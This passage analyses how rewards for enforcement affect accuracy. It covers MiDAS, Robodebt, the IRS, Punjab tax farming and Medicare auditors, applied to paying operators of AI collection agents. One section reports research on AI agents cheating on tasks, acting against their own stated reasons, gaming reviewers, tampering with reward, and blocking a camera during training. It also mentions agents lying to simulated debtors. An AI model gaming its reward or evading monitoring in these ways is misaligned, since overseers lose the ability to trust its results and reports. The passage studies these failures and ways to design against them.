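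Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone and found that 93 percent were wrong. The fullest count, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85 percent of those made by the computer alone and 44 percent of those that an investigator had also handled. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the investigators helped. But an investigator's involvement clearly did not make a finding reliable.

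These percentages imply that about 44,000 of the unappealed fraud findings were wrong. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrongful findings, close to the reversal rate of 0.1 in the running example.

Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud still owed money. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. It also attributes 72 percent of an earlier batch of 6,872 reversals, all from cases with some staff involvement, to averaged wages, a method that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.

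MiDAS therefore often inflated how serious an offence was, as the thief-takers' witnesses did. In the running example, treating an $800 mistake as fraud under Michigan's rules would raise the demand to $4,000. An operator with a 20 percent share of everything would then keep $800 instead of $160, even with no new evidence about what the person had earned.

The penalties went into an account that, until 2015, could be used only to run the agency. The account's annual revenue, which also included penalties on employers, rose from $26.7 million in the year before MiDAS to $61.0 million in fiscal 2016 (Gielczyk 2019, *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*). Enforcement was formally linked to revenue, but the agency spent only about $1.1 million a year from the account in the first two years of MiDAS, so it is hard to argue that the agency built the system to fund itself. Legislators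 later used the growing balance for job training and moved $10 million into the state's general budget. Nobody knows how much of the revenue came from people the system had wrongly accused.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a later law required human verification, according to the Associated Press (2017). The agency had demanded $19,910 from one claimant, Grant Bauserman, and taken his tax refund before it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for this kind of violation of their constitutional rights. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).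 Only 3,206 people qualified, the television station WXYZ reported.

In the separate federal case, two agency supervisors won immunity in 2023. The evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. The appeals court decided only that no clearly established law had forbidden the questionnaires and notices, and left open whether they were constitutional.

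### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar error on a larger scale with Robodebt, an automated scheme launched in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Robodebt was not a learning agent either. According to the legal magazine LSJ, it averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have been working all year. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady.

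The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although nobody had told them to keep the evidence, according to a passage of the official inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. If they couldn't, the scheme used the average. A missing payslip therefore counted in the government's favour, as an unanswered questionnaire did in Michigan.

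The financial pressure behind Robodebt came from a savings forecast, not from anyone's pay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the minister for social services put the scheme forward as a budget measure. The government expected the package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, according to extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). Once a budget includes such a sum, an official who insists on real payslips creates a shortfall that someone has to explain. In the preface published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The evidence of a financial motive is therefore stronger than in Michigan.

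The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then, the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government settled a class action in 2020, mainly by repaying or cancelling debts. The inquiry then uncovered new evidence of misconduct by officials, and the claimants' lawyers reopened the case. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings it was supposed to produce.

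### Settlements that hide weak evidence

Thief-takers also profited from people they did not prosecute. They could hold the threat of arrest over thieves, and the historian Ruth Paley counts extortion and blackmail among the McDaniel gang's practices. An enforcer can apply similar pressure quite legally by setting a high penalty and offering to drop it. (A tax collector on performance pay may use the same threat to demand a bribe.)

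In the running example, suppose the agent tells a man who owes nothing that he can pay $800 now or contest the demand and risk owing $4,000. If his chance of winning is w, contesting costs him $4,000 × (1 − w) on average, even without legal fees. Paying costs him less if w is below 80 percent. If w is 70 percent, for example, contesting costs him $1,200 on average.

If he accepts, nobody will overturn the demand, and the operator's expected gain from a demand it knows to be wrong rises from $142 to $158. The file then records a voluntary repayment, so a model trained on past collections would learn to treat the demand as sound.

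According to the plaintiffs, some people accused by MiDAS paid $250 a month with no end date, and agency supervisors told staff to oppose cancelling such debts in bankruptcy. AI agents can also pressure people in conversation, as the simulated debt collectors did when they lied to customers.

### Reward hacking in current models

A modern AI agent can find its own shortcuts, whereas MiDAS and Robodebt could use only those that people had built into them. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, including mathematics, office work and programming. In most of them, the instructions or the setting made clear that the agent should do its own work, but the answer or another forbidden aid was available. The agents' average cheating rates ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. In office work, the category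 most like handling a benefits file, the rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

The agents often cheated less when told not to cheat, but the instruction did not reliably stop them, and one model cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. Agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. One agent wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened it in the next step. An overseer therefore can't treat an agent's stated reasons as proof of how it reached a result.

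Checking only the result is no better. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed automatic checks. On one programming benchmark, it confirmed cheating on 24 percent of the tasks passed by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 73 percent of those passed by the company's later model Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2 percent with GPT-5.1 to 68 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate then fell to 11 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and to zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under different conditions, so these figures show a trend but not its cause.

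A model that doesn't cheat in programming may still cheat at other tasks, so the recent fall doesn't show that developers have solved the problem. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra again didn't cheat in programming, but it cheated in 90 percent of attempts at mathematical research and in every attempt at tedious calculations. Its average across all categories was 47 percent, and Fable 5.1's was 46 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games, also found that cheating in one setting did not predict cheating in another. An operator who buys a model that didn't cheat in programming tests still has to test it on benefits files.

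Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates of only 0 to 13.9 percent. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4 percent of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another. Luo and colleagues note that this may be because o3 could see how the first set would be scored. An enforcement agent can similarly see how it will be scored if its instructions state exactly what counts as a recovery.

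Agents can also learn such habits in training. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic reversed a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned and to add excessive disclaimers to score well on honesty. They also cite controlled studies in which models rewarded for simple forms of gaming went on to tamper with their reward. A collection agent rewarded for small exaggerations in training might therefore learn more serious forms of gaming, such as tampering with its reward, although none of these studies involved enforcement.

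An agent's score can fall when it stops cheating. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5 on the programming benchmark, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. An operator paid a share of the money its agent recovers could see a similar drop after the cheating is removed and mistake it for a fault.

### A check for each method

Before an agency pays for a result, it should write down the exact fact it is paying for. In the running example, the fact is that a particular person received $800 too much, and a payment into the agency's account does not prove it. The agency can then list which records the agent writes, which thresholds the agent or operator can change, and who else could confirm the fact.

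| Method | Records the agent may write | Thresholds it may move | Who else can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing offences | Forms, guidance and reminders | Deadlines and reporting rules | Staff who compare breach rates under different forms |
| Inventing evidence | Case summaries, calculations and notes of calls | What counts as a correction to the data | The employer or bank that holds the original record |
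| Lowering the standard of proof | The stated grounds for the decision | The score that triggers a demand, and what silence means | An investigator who obtains the missing evidence |
| Pressing targets to settle | Letters, offers and records of consent | Penalties, discounts and time to accept | The target, and a reviewer who treats the case as contested |

To detect induced offences, the agency can randomly give some claimants the agent's new form and others the old one. If 50 in every 1,000 misreport their income on the old form and 80 in every 1,000 on the new one, the new form caused 30 of those 80 breaches. An audit of the 80 files would not reveal this, because every one contains a genuine breach.

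To detect invented evidence, a reviewer needs original records that the agent cannot edit. The reviewer should compare the demand with payroll data that came directly from the employer, because the agent's own summary could repeat the same falsehood. The agency can also give the agent test files that do not support a demand and check whether it invents support. If it does, the agency needs to run new tests after each fix, because the agent may find another way to do it. Luo and colleagues found that after a repair blocked one route to protected information, an agent could still reach it by another.

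To check the agent's standard of proof, the agency should list every assumption the agent uses in place of evidence, such as treating average wages as a particular week's wages or silence as proof of intent. It can then investigate a sample of cases to find how often each assumption holds. It should also run the agent every month on a fixed set of old files. If the same 1,000 files produce 700 demands in January and 900 in June, the increase comes from a change in the agent or its thresholds, not in the public's behaviour.

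Reviewers should sample settled cases separately, because a low reversal rate among them doesn't show that the cases were sound. They should investigate each sampled case as if the target had contested it, and read what the agent told the target before the target paid. If targets settle as readily when the case against them is weak as when it is strong, they are probably responding to the threat rather than the evidence.

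## Choosing what to reward

An agency that can tell real recoveries from faked ones still has to decide whether recoveries are the right thing to pay for. In the running example, the operator keeps 20 percent of the money its agent recovers. The agency could instead pay a fixed fee, pay for a different result, or pay for careful work and accurate judgements. Each option has an equivalent in training, where a grade replaces the payment.

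| What earns the reward | What it encourages | What it neglects | Equivalent in training an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a flat fee or salary | Following instructions | Effort on difficult files | The agent imitates examples of well-handled cases, with no grade for results |
| Each successful demand (a bounty) | Many quick demands | The size of the overpayment, and closing the files of people who owe nothing | One point for every demand that succeeds |
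| A percentage of the money | Large, easily collected sums | Prevention, and remedies other than money | Points in proportion to dollars recovered |
| Overall compliance | Preventing overpayments | Eligible people who are frightened away | One grade for the whole caseload, based on the overpayment rate |
| A sound process | Careful steps | Whether the decision was right | A reviewer grades each step |
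| Accuracy | Honest estimates of how likely a violation is | How much is at stake in each case | A score that compares the stated probability with the truth |

### Work that nobody measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a benefits officer works 40 hours a week for a salary and, as the agency asks, spends 25 of them sending demands and 15 checking evidence. The agency can count demands but can't see how carefully the officer checks. If it adds a $5 bonus per demand, every hour of checking costs the officer money, and in the simplest version of the model the officer stops checking altogether. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best incentive payment can be zero if an important task is unmeasured and competes for the worker's effort, even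 if the employer measures the other task perfectly.

Most officers have a conscience, so the real effect is usually milder. An AI agent has no 40-hour limit, so it would have time to check every file and send every demand. But checking would also reduce its reward by stopping some demands. Suppose payslips would show that 20 of every 100 targets owe nothing, and that 10 percent of wrongful demands are reversed. An agent that checks the payslips would forgo 18 demands that would have counted as successes. Training on successful demands would therefore weaken the habit of checking, even if checking took no time or money.

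### A flat fee or salary

A salary removes an officer's financial reason to send a wrongful demand, but the officer can still gain from taking a bribe. Becker and Stigler proposed letting enforcers keep the fines, and also proposed paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that the risk of losing the job would outweigh the gain from a bribe. If an officer who takes a $400 bribe runs a 5 percent risk of dismissal, the job has to be worth at least $8,000 more than the officer's next-best option. Becker and Stigler also suggested that new officials post a bond, draw income from it while they serve, and get it back as a pension if they stay honest.

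Bribery is not a concern with an AI agent, but a flat fee gives its operator a reason to do too little work. On a fixed annual fee, the operator saves the $2 cost of a quick look on every file it ignores. On a fixed fee of $5 per file, it makes $3 if it closes a case after a quick look and loses $5 if it first buys wage records for $8. The prospect of losing the contract can deter poor work, as the high wage does in Becker and Stigler's proposal, but only if the agency checks the work often enough to notice poor quality.

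American law already requires something close to flat pay for tax enforcers. Congress held hearings and passed the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 after several taxpayers lost their homes and livelihoods to the IRS in well-publicised cases, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Section 1204 bars managers from evaluating enforcement staff by records of results, such as dollars collected or seizures made, and from setting or suggesting quotas. Managers must rate employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly, and supervisors must certify every quarter whether anyone has used results in a forbidden way.

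Later reviews found few breaches of the central ban. TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) reports 12 violations for fiscal 2021, 13 for 2022, 7 for 2023 and none for 2024. The ban covers about 37,000 employees, but for 2024 the reviewers read evaluations from only three units, which employ about a tenth of them. Those units did not include the division for small businesses and the self-employed, which has half of the covered staff. A review of written evaluations would also miss a target that a manager mentioned in conversation.

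Compliance with the other two duties was worse. Of 142 sampled personnel files, 29 had no signed record that the employee had received the fair-treatment standard. In the quarterly certifications, 874 answers indicated a possible misuse of results, but only 6 had a matching report. The IRS told TIGTA that 746 of the managers concerned had misunderstood the questions. If so, the violations may not have occurred, but the certifications are also poor evidence that managers obey the law.

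An agency can evidently enforce on a large scale without judging its staff by results. IRS levies, which take money from wages and bank accounts, fell from 3.7 million in 1997 to about 220,000 in 2000, but were back at 3.7 million by 2006 with the ban still in force. Seizures of property fell from 10,090 in fiscal 1997 to 161 in 1999, according to TRAC's *IRS Collection Enforcement*. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2015) recalls a common belief that the agency's new emphasis on service was incompatible with robust collection. But seizures had already dropped to 2,307 in fiscal 1998, and Congress passed the law less than three months before that year ended, so the hearings and the public anger probably explain much of the fall. These counts don't show whether the IRS enforced against the right people.

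Section 1204 concerns how managers evaluate employees, so an agency could obey it and still reward an AI agent for results. An equivalent rule for AI agents would have to cover the grades they receive in training, their instructions and their thresholds.

### A bounty

Bounties work best when the target's guilt is not in doubt and the hard part is finding them. Lemos and Minzner cite a study of American defendants who failed to appear in court after a bail company had guaranteed their return. It found that the companies' bounty hunters were considerably better than the police at recapturing them. A court record already shows that the defendant missed the hearing, so a bounty hunter who brings in the right person can hardly be wrong about the violation (p is close to 1 in the notation of the running example).

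The benefits agency, by contrast, knows where most of its targets live but often doesn't know whether they owe anything. A bounty of $160 would pay the operator for sending the letter, the easy part of the job, but not for finding out that the letter shouldn't be sent. The operator could also earn four bounties by splitting one demand for $800 into four demands for $200 each.

An agent that earns one point in training for each successful demand has the same incentives. Subtracting a point for each reversal would help only where targets appeal. Adding a point for each file the agent closes would also reward inaction, and the agent would do best by closing any file it expected to lose.

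### A percentage of recovery

Letting an agency with weak enforcement keep a percentage of what it collects can give it a reason to act. Lemos and Minzner make the best case for this. Their example is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which polices dangerous products and which critics had long accused of doing too little. In 2008 Congress raised the maximum penalty per violator from $1.25 million to $15 million, but gave the commission no reason to use its new power. The commission's total penalties rose from $3.7 million in 2008 to $9.8 million in 2009, then fell back to an average of about $4.9 million over the next three years.

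Lemos and Minzner suggest that letting an agency keep penalties in a fund for its own work might supply that reason. The agency would also no longer depend entirely on Congress for money. But they call such incentives "an engine, not a rudder", because they motivate an agency without directing it to the cases that matter most. An agency might collect many small, easy penalties and advertise the total. If the law caps the fund, the incentive stops at the cap. The Securities and Exchange Commission won orders for $2.8 billion in fiscal 2011, far more than the budget of about $1.6 billion it requested for 2013. A fund capped near its budget would therefore hardly have changed its behaviour.

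A percentage can also reward delay. Lemos and Minzner point out that a private victim has a reason to stop a violation early, whereas an agency funded by penalties does not suffer the harm. Suppose the AI agent notices that a woman is being overpaid $100 a month. If it tells her after one month, the operator's share is $20. If it waits eight months, the share is $160 and she has to repay $800 that she has probably spent. Training on dollars per case would favour an agent that happened to raise overpayments late, even if nobody planned it.

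Becker and Stigler's argument about bribes also works less well when the officer keeps a percentage than when he keeps the whole fine. If a taxpayer owes $800 and the officer keeps 20 percent of recoveries, dropping the case costs the officer $160. Any bribe between $160 and $800 leaves both better off. The share raises the lowest bribe the officer will accept, but only a share of 100 percent rules out a bribe that benefits both. Some taxpayers will pay the higher bribe, and others will pay the tax instead.

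Both happened in Pakistan, in the first large field experiment on the question. Khan, Khwaja and Olken, in *Tax Farming Redux*, worked with the government of Punjab province, which used public lotteries to assign its 482 urban property tax areas to performance pay or to a comparison group. In the areas with performance pay, teams of three officials received on average 30 percent of whatever they collected above a benchmark based on past revenue. Many of them at least doubled their salaries. The experiment lasted two years and tested three schemes:

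- Under the revenue scheme, pay depended only on the money collected.
- The "revenue plus" scheme used the same formula, but added or subtracted three-quarters of a basic salary according to how the area ranked on taxpayer satisfaction and accurate assessments. An independent survey measured both.
- Under the flexible bonus scheme, a committee of senior officials ranked the teams by several criteria, including a director's opinion.

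Over the two years, revenue grew by about 41 percent in the areas with performance pay and 28 percent in the others. By the second year, teams on the revenue scheme collected about 14 percent more than the comparison group, and teams on the "revenue plus" scheme collected about 10 percent more. Teams on the flexible bonus collected about 6 percent more, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. On average, performance pay did not measurably change taxpayers' satisfaction or the accuracy of assessments. The scheme that paid for accuracy did not improve it and may have made it slightly worse.

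Most of the extra money came from a small number of valuable properties that officials added to the tax rolls or revalued. More than half of the newly listed properties existed before the experiment began, and inspectors had probably known about many of them. The researchers' own surveyors measured these properties and found that, on average, officials had taxed them at the right value. These measurements are much better evidence of accurate valuation than a low number of appeals, although appeals did not rise either.

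Owners of the other properties paid no more tax, but they reported that bribes for properties like theirs had become more frequent and that the going amount had risen by about 32 percent, or $6. The amount is approximate because Khan and colleagues asked about similar properties, since few people would answer questions about their own. The pattern fits the bargaining explanation well, since the owners who moved to honest assessment did not report the higher bribes.

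The experiment is good evidence that paying for revenue can work where officials have been ignoring real liabilities and an outsider can measure what is actually owed. It is weaker evidence for paying the operator of an AI agent this way. Much of the gain came from officials who stopped protecting people they knew about, and an agent has no such arrangements to give up. The properties in Punjab were also undertaxed on average, so more enforcement tended to correct errors, whereas most of the agent's extra demands in the running example are wrong.

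### Overall compliance

An agency can also pay the operator for the condition it wants, such as few overpayments, however the operator achieves it. The operator would then earn as much from a clearer form or a timely reminder as from a successful demand for repayment, and would lose money by waiting for a debt to grow.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows why paying auditors only for the violations they catch can destroy the deterrent that the payment is meant to create. In its model, private auditors check AI companies on behalf of a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones. A good auditor catches unsafe conduct 60 percent of the time, and a bad one never does, but the good auditor spends one more unit of money. The companies can tell which kind of auditor they have. Under the conditions that matter most, they behave safely with a good auditor and unsafely with a bad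 one.

Suppose the government pays auditors 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. A good auditor deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it invested in good methods. A bad auditor also catches nobody, but it loses nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing in good methods, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty would not help, because a good auditor would still have nobody to catch.

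Bova et al. prefer to pay every auditor the 1.2 units and take the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. The good auditor now keeps 0.2 units after costs, even though it has caught nobody. The bad auditor misses the companies that have turned unsafe, loses the payment and ends up with 0.

Even in the model, the rule fails when companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does. A good auditor then keeps the payment only 36 percent of the time and ends up with about −0.57, so a bad auditor again does better. Raising the payment above about 2.8 units would fix this but would lead to too much regulation where the risks are low. The government also needs its own way of discovering what the auditors missed. If companies choose their own auditors, they may prefer lenient ones. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to similar proposals for this reason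 and would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on each assessment.

A bigger difficulty arises when the enforcer can sanction people. The auditors in the model never accuse a safe company, so the government only has to penalise them for what they miss. If the benefits agency took money back from its operator only for missed overpayments, the operator could protect its fee by demanding repayment from every claimant, so the fee has to fall for wrongful demands too.

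Measuring compliance is also slow and expensive. Suppose the true share of claimants with an overpayment falls from 5 to 4 percent. With random samples of 1,000 claimants before and after, chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in seven. Detecting the change reliably would require nearly 7,000 claimants in each sample. The share may also fall because threatening letters persuade people with complicated but valid claims to give up their benefits, so the agency should also track how many eligible people claim.

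Overall compliance is a poor reward for training the agent. The result arrives months after the agent acts and depends on thousands of decisions, the economy and changes in the law, so a training algorithm can hardly identify which of the agent's steps contributed to it. The measure is more useful in the operator's contract, where a yearly payment can reflect a whole year's work.

### A sound process

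Section 1204 still lets managers examine how an employee handled a particular case, because judging the work is different from counting results. A process-based reward makes this kind of examination systematic. A reviewer might ask whether the agent obtained the original payslips, considered innocent explanations and gave the target time to reply. An agent that did all this could earn full marks for closing a file.

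In training, process-based feedback means grading the intermediate steps instead of only the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems. Both produced a similar share of correct final answers, but getting correct reasoning as well required grading the steps or using a learned grader that imitated such feedback. An enforcement agency needs correct reasoning because most of its files have no known correct answer to check a decision against.

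Grading the steps is not enough if later results still influence training, because in ordinary reinforcement learning a reward at the end strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. Suppose an agent is rewarded for the money its operator keeps. The operator keeps $100 on average after a clear first letter and $130 after a confusing one, because fewer people reply to the confusing letter. That extra $30 makes the agent more likely to send the confusing letter again, even though the letter earns nothing on the day it goes out. A reviewer's small mark for each letter's clarity may not outweigh the money.

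Farquhar and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") as a way to cut this connection. The training is myopic because each step earns credit only for its own immediate grade, not for later results. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer who grades the step considers where it is likely to lead. If the overseer gives the clear letter 0.9 and the confusing one 0.2, the agent learns to send the clear one, and the $30 has no effect on that choice.

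The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. In the second, a model reviewing loan applications learned to pass hidden information about applicants from one step to the next. In the third, a simple simulated agent that was supposed to push one box into a hole learned to block the camera watching it so that it could push in more. MONA prevented all three behaviours without the overseer having to recognise them, because the agent had nothing to gain in an early step from preparing a later one.

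An agent trained on its overseer's approval can't discover a good long-term plan that the overseer fails to appreciate, so it may perform worse than one trained on results. It can still game a single step, for example by writing a summary that only looks thorough. The protection also weakens if overseers base their approval on later results. If a supervisor learned that confusing letters bring in money and began to approve them, the agent would again have an incentive to write them.

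A process reward also depends on the reviewer's list of good steps. If the list leaves out a check for a common innocent explanation, an agent that follows every step will still make the same wrongful demand whenever that explanation applies. Since agents' accounts of their own steps are unreliable, the reviewer should grade the log of records opened and messages sent.

### Accuracy

The last option in the table rewards the agent for being right about whether a violation occurred, whichever way the answer goes. For each file, the agent states a probability r that the target really owes the money. An independent audit then establishes the truth, y, which is 1 if the target owes the money and 0 if not. The reward is

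1 − (r − y)²

An agent that states a 0.9 probability that a person owes money scores 0.99 if they do and 0.19 if they don't. If it states 0.1, the scores are reversed, so clearing an innocent person scores the same as identifying someone who owes money. The formula doesn't include dollar amounts or the number of demands.

To see that honesty is the best policy, let p be the real chance that the person owes the money, given the evidence in the file. The expected reward is

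1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The agent can change only the last term, and that term is smallest when r equals p. If p is 0.3, an honest report of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average. Overstating the case at 0.9 earns 0.43, and dismissing it at 0 earns 0.70.

Squaring the error matters because the simpler reward 1 − |r − y| would teach the agent to present every probable case as certain. When p is 0.6, the agent would earn 0.52 on average by stating 0.6 but 0.60 by stating 1.

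The agency sets the cut-off for acting separately from the reward. If a wrongful demand is twice as bad as a missed overpayment, as assumed earlier, the agency would send a demand only if r is above two-thirds. If the agency later decides that wrongful demands are worse than it thought, it can raise the cut-off without retraining the agent.

An accuracy reward also encourages investigation. Learning the truth raises the expected reward from 1 − p(1 − p) to 1, a gain of p(1 − p). If a perfect score is worth $40 to the operator, learning the truth is worth $10 on a file with a p of 0.5 and $3.60 on a file with a p of 0.1. The operator would pay $8 for wage records in the first case but not in the second. An agency that wants the operator to investigate weak files has to pay more per point or buy the records itself.

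Developers can use the same formula to grade a model during training on files where an auditor has established the truth. A related experiment suggests that rewards can also teach a model when not to answer. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, a preliminary report on AI coding agents, describes training where one model attempts a problem, another checks the attempt, and the rewards adapt to their behaviour. The report describes about 32 percent fewer made-up solutions than under the strongest main alternative, partly because the rewards influenced when the first model abstained. The method needs more computing power and is more complicated to run, and the experiment does not show that an enforcement agent would abstain from a doubtful accusation.

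The operator can still game an accuracy reward if it chooses the files. An honest agent averages 0.91 on files with a p of 0.1 or 0.9 but only 0.75 where p is 0.5, so the operator would avoid the doubtful ones. Every file also adds to the reward, which gives the operator a reason to open more. The agency should therefore fix both the list and the number of files. It can give an $8,000 case more weight than an $80 one without encouraging dishonesty, as long as it sets the weights before it sees the agent's answers or the audit results.

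The choice of files to audit also affects what the agent reports. Suppose the agency audits only the files that led to a demand and gives no reward for the rest. An agent with a p of 0.5 would earn nothing by reporting that figure, because 0.5 is below the cut-off and no demand would go out. If it reported 0.67, it would trigger a demand and earn about 0.72 on average. An agency avoids this by drawing audits at random from all files, including those on which it took no action.

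Finally, any bias in the record of the truth carries over to the reward. Suppose 40 of 100 people owe money, and 30 of the other 60 never answer the auditor's letters. If the auditor counts silence as proof of a debt, the record will contain 70 violations. The agent will then earn the most by stating a 0.7 probability of a debt for each person, and if the agency's cut-off is two-thirds, it will send demands to all 100.

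## Setting clawbacks, penalties and random audits

Some agencies can't switch to rewarding accuracy because a statute or an existing contract commits them to paying a percentage of recoveries. They can still make wrongful demands costly for the operator, usually starting with a clawback. But a clawback removes the gain only from demands that someone overturns. Suppose the operator knowingly sends ten wrongful demands, earning $160 on each, and one of the ten targets wins an appeal. The operator returns $160, keeps $1,440 and spends $20 on handling, so it is still $1,420 ahead.

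### The penalty that removes the gain

To cancel that gain, the single reversal would have to cost the operator $1,420 on top of the returned fee. More generally, let L be the penalty for each reversal. A demand that the operator knows to be wrong then brings in, on average,

(1 − q)R − qL − c

which is zero when

L = [R(1 − q) − c]/q

If the agent's cost is $2, the penalty has to be $1,420 when targets overturn one wrongful demand in ten (q = 0.1), but only about $103 when they overturn six in ten (q = 0.6). The people least able to appeal need the largest penalty to protect them, which here is almost fourteen times the smaller one.

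A single penalty will therefore be too low for people who rarely appeal or too high for people who often do. At $103, the operator still makes about $132 on each knowingly wrong demand to a person who rarely appeals. At $1,420, it breaks even on those demands but loses money on demands to people who often appeal, unless the probability p that the demand is right is above 83 percent. It would then pursue a case that is 10 percent likely to be right against someone without a lawyer, but drop a case that is 80 percent likely to be right against someone with one.

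The formula also covers only demands that are certain to be wrong. The 300 weak files from the earlier example, with p at 0.1 and q at 0.1, would still earn the operator $15.80 each under a $1,420 penalty. To make the operator stop at a chosen cut-off, p*, the agency needs

L = (R − c)/[q(1 − p*)] − R

For a cut-off of two-thirds and a q of 0.1, that is $4,580 per reversal, nearly six times the average demand. Few contractors would accept those terms, and a small contractor might go bankrupt before paying.

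### Adding random audits

A random audit is an independent re-examination of cases drawn by chance, whether or not the target complained. If audits catch a wrongful demand with probability a, a demand survives only when both the appeal and the audit miss it, so the reversal rate becomes

1 − (1 − q)(1 − a)

With a at 0.2, the required penalties fall:

| | Reversal rate without audits | Penalty needed | Reversal rate with audits | Penalty needed |
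|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who rarely contests | 0.10 | $1,420 | 0.28 | $404 |
| Person who often contests | 0.60 | $103 | 0.68 | $72 |

Audits help most where appeals are rare, so they also narrow the gap between the two people. The chance of catching the error, a, is lower than the share of cases audited if auditors miss some errors. If they detect 80 percent of errors, the agency has to audit a quarter of all demands to bring a to 0.2. If each re-examination costs $150, the same as a human officer's work in the example, this adds an average of $37.50 per demand.

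Measuring the error rate takes far fewer audits than deterring errors one at a time. The sample needed to estimate a rate w to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × w(1 − w)/d²

If about 5 percent of demands are wrongful and the agency wants to estimate that rate to within 1 percentage point, it needs to audit about 1,800 randomly chosen cases (3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.0001). Halving the margin to half a point would take about 7,300. The sample size hardly depends on how many demands the agent sends, unless the total is only a few thousand. An agency that wants a separate estimate for people who write in a language other than English needs another 1,800 cases from that group.

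An agency can also use such a sample to charge the operator for wrongful demands that nobody has identified. Suppose the agent sends 100,000 demands a year, and 90 of the 1,800 audited are wrongful. The agency estimates that about 5,000 were wrongful in total, give or take 1,000, and takes back the $160 fee for each, less whatever it has already recovered through appeals. The operator then loses its full fee, on average, for each wrongful demand, so it loses $2 by sending one it knows to be wrong, whether or not the target can appeal. The audits cost $270,000, compared with $3.75 million for auditing a quarter of the demands. To make the operator send only demands that are at least two-thirds likely to be correct, the agency would charge $474 per estimated wrongful demand instead of $160.

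This depends on the auditors finding the errors in the cases they draw. If they read only the agent's own summaries and miss half the wrongful demands, the estimate and the charge will both be half what they should be.

### Medicare's recovery auditors

The fullest evidence on clawbacks in practice comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, hires private firms called recovery audit contractors to find claims that Medicare should not have paid. An algorithm flags claims, and for most hospital cases a nurse or medical coder then reads the patient's records. Congress requires CMS to pay the contractors a contingency fee. In fiscal 2016 the base fee was 10.4 to 14.4 percent, and somewhat higher for medical equipment, according to CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service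 for Fiscal Year 2016*.

The auditors also earn a fee for finding that Medicare underpaid a hospital or doctor. That year they returned $69 million in underpayments and collected $404 million in overpayments. The operator in the running example earns nothing for finding people the agency underpaid.

The first clawback was weak because, under a contract from the 2005 pilot reproduced on the filings site CapEdge, an auditor that won the first appeal kept its fee even if it lost a later one. CMS later required auditors to return the fee after a loss at any level, according to Part B Insider's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*. This change raises q in the formula even if targets appeal no more often than before.

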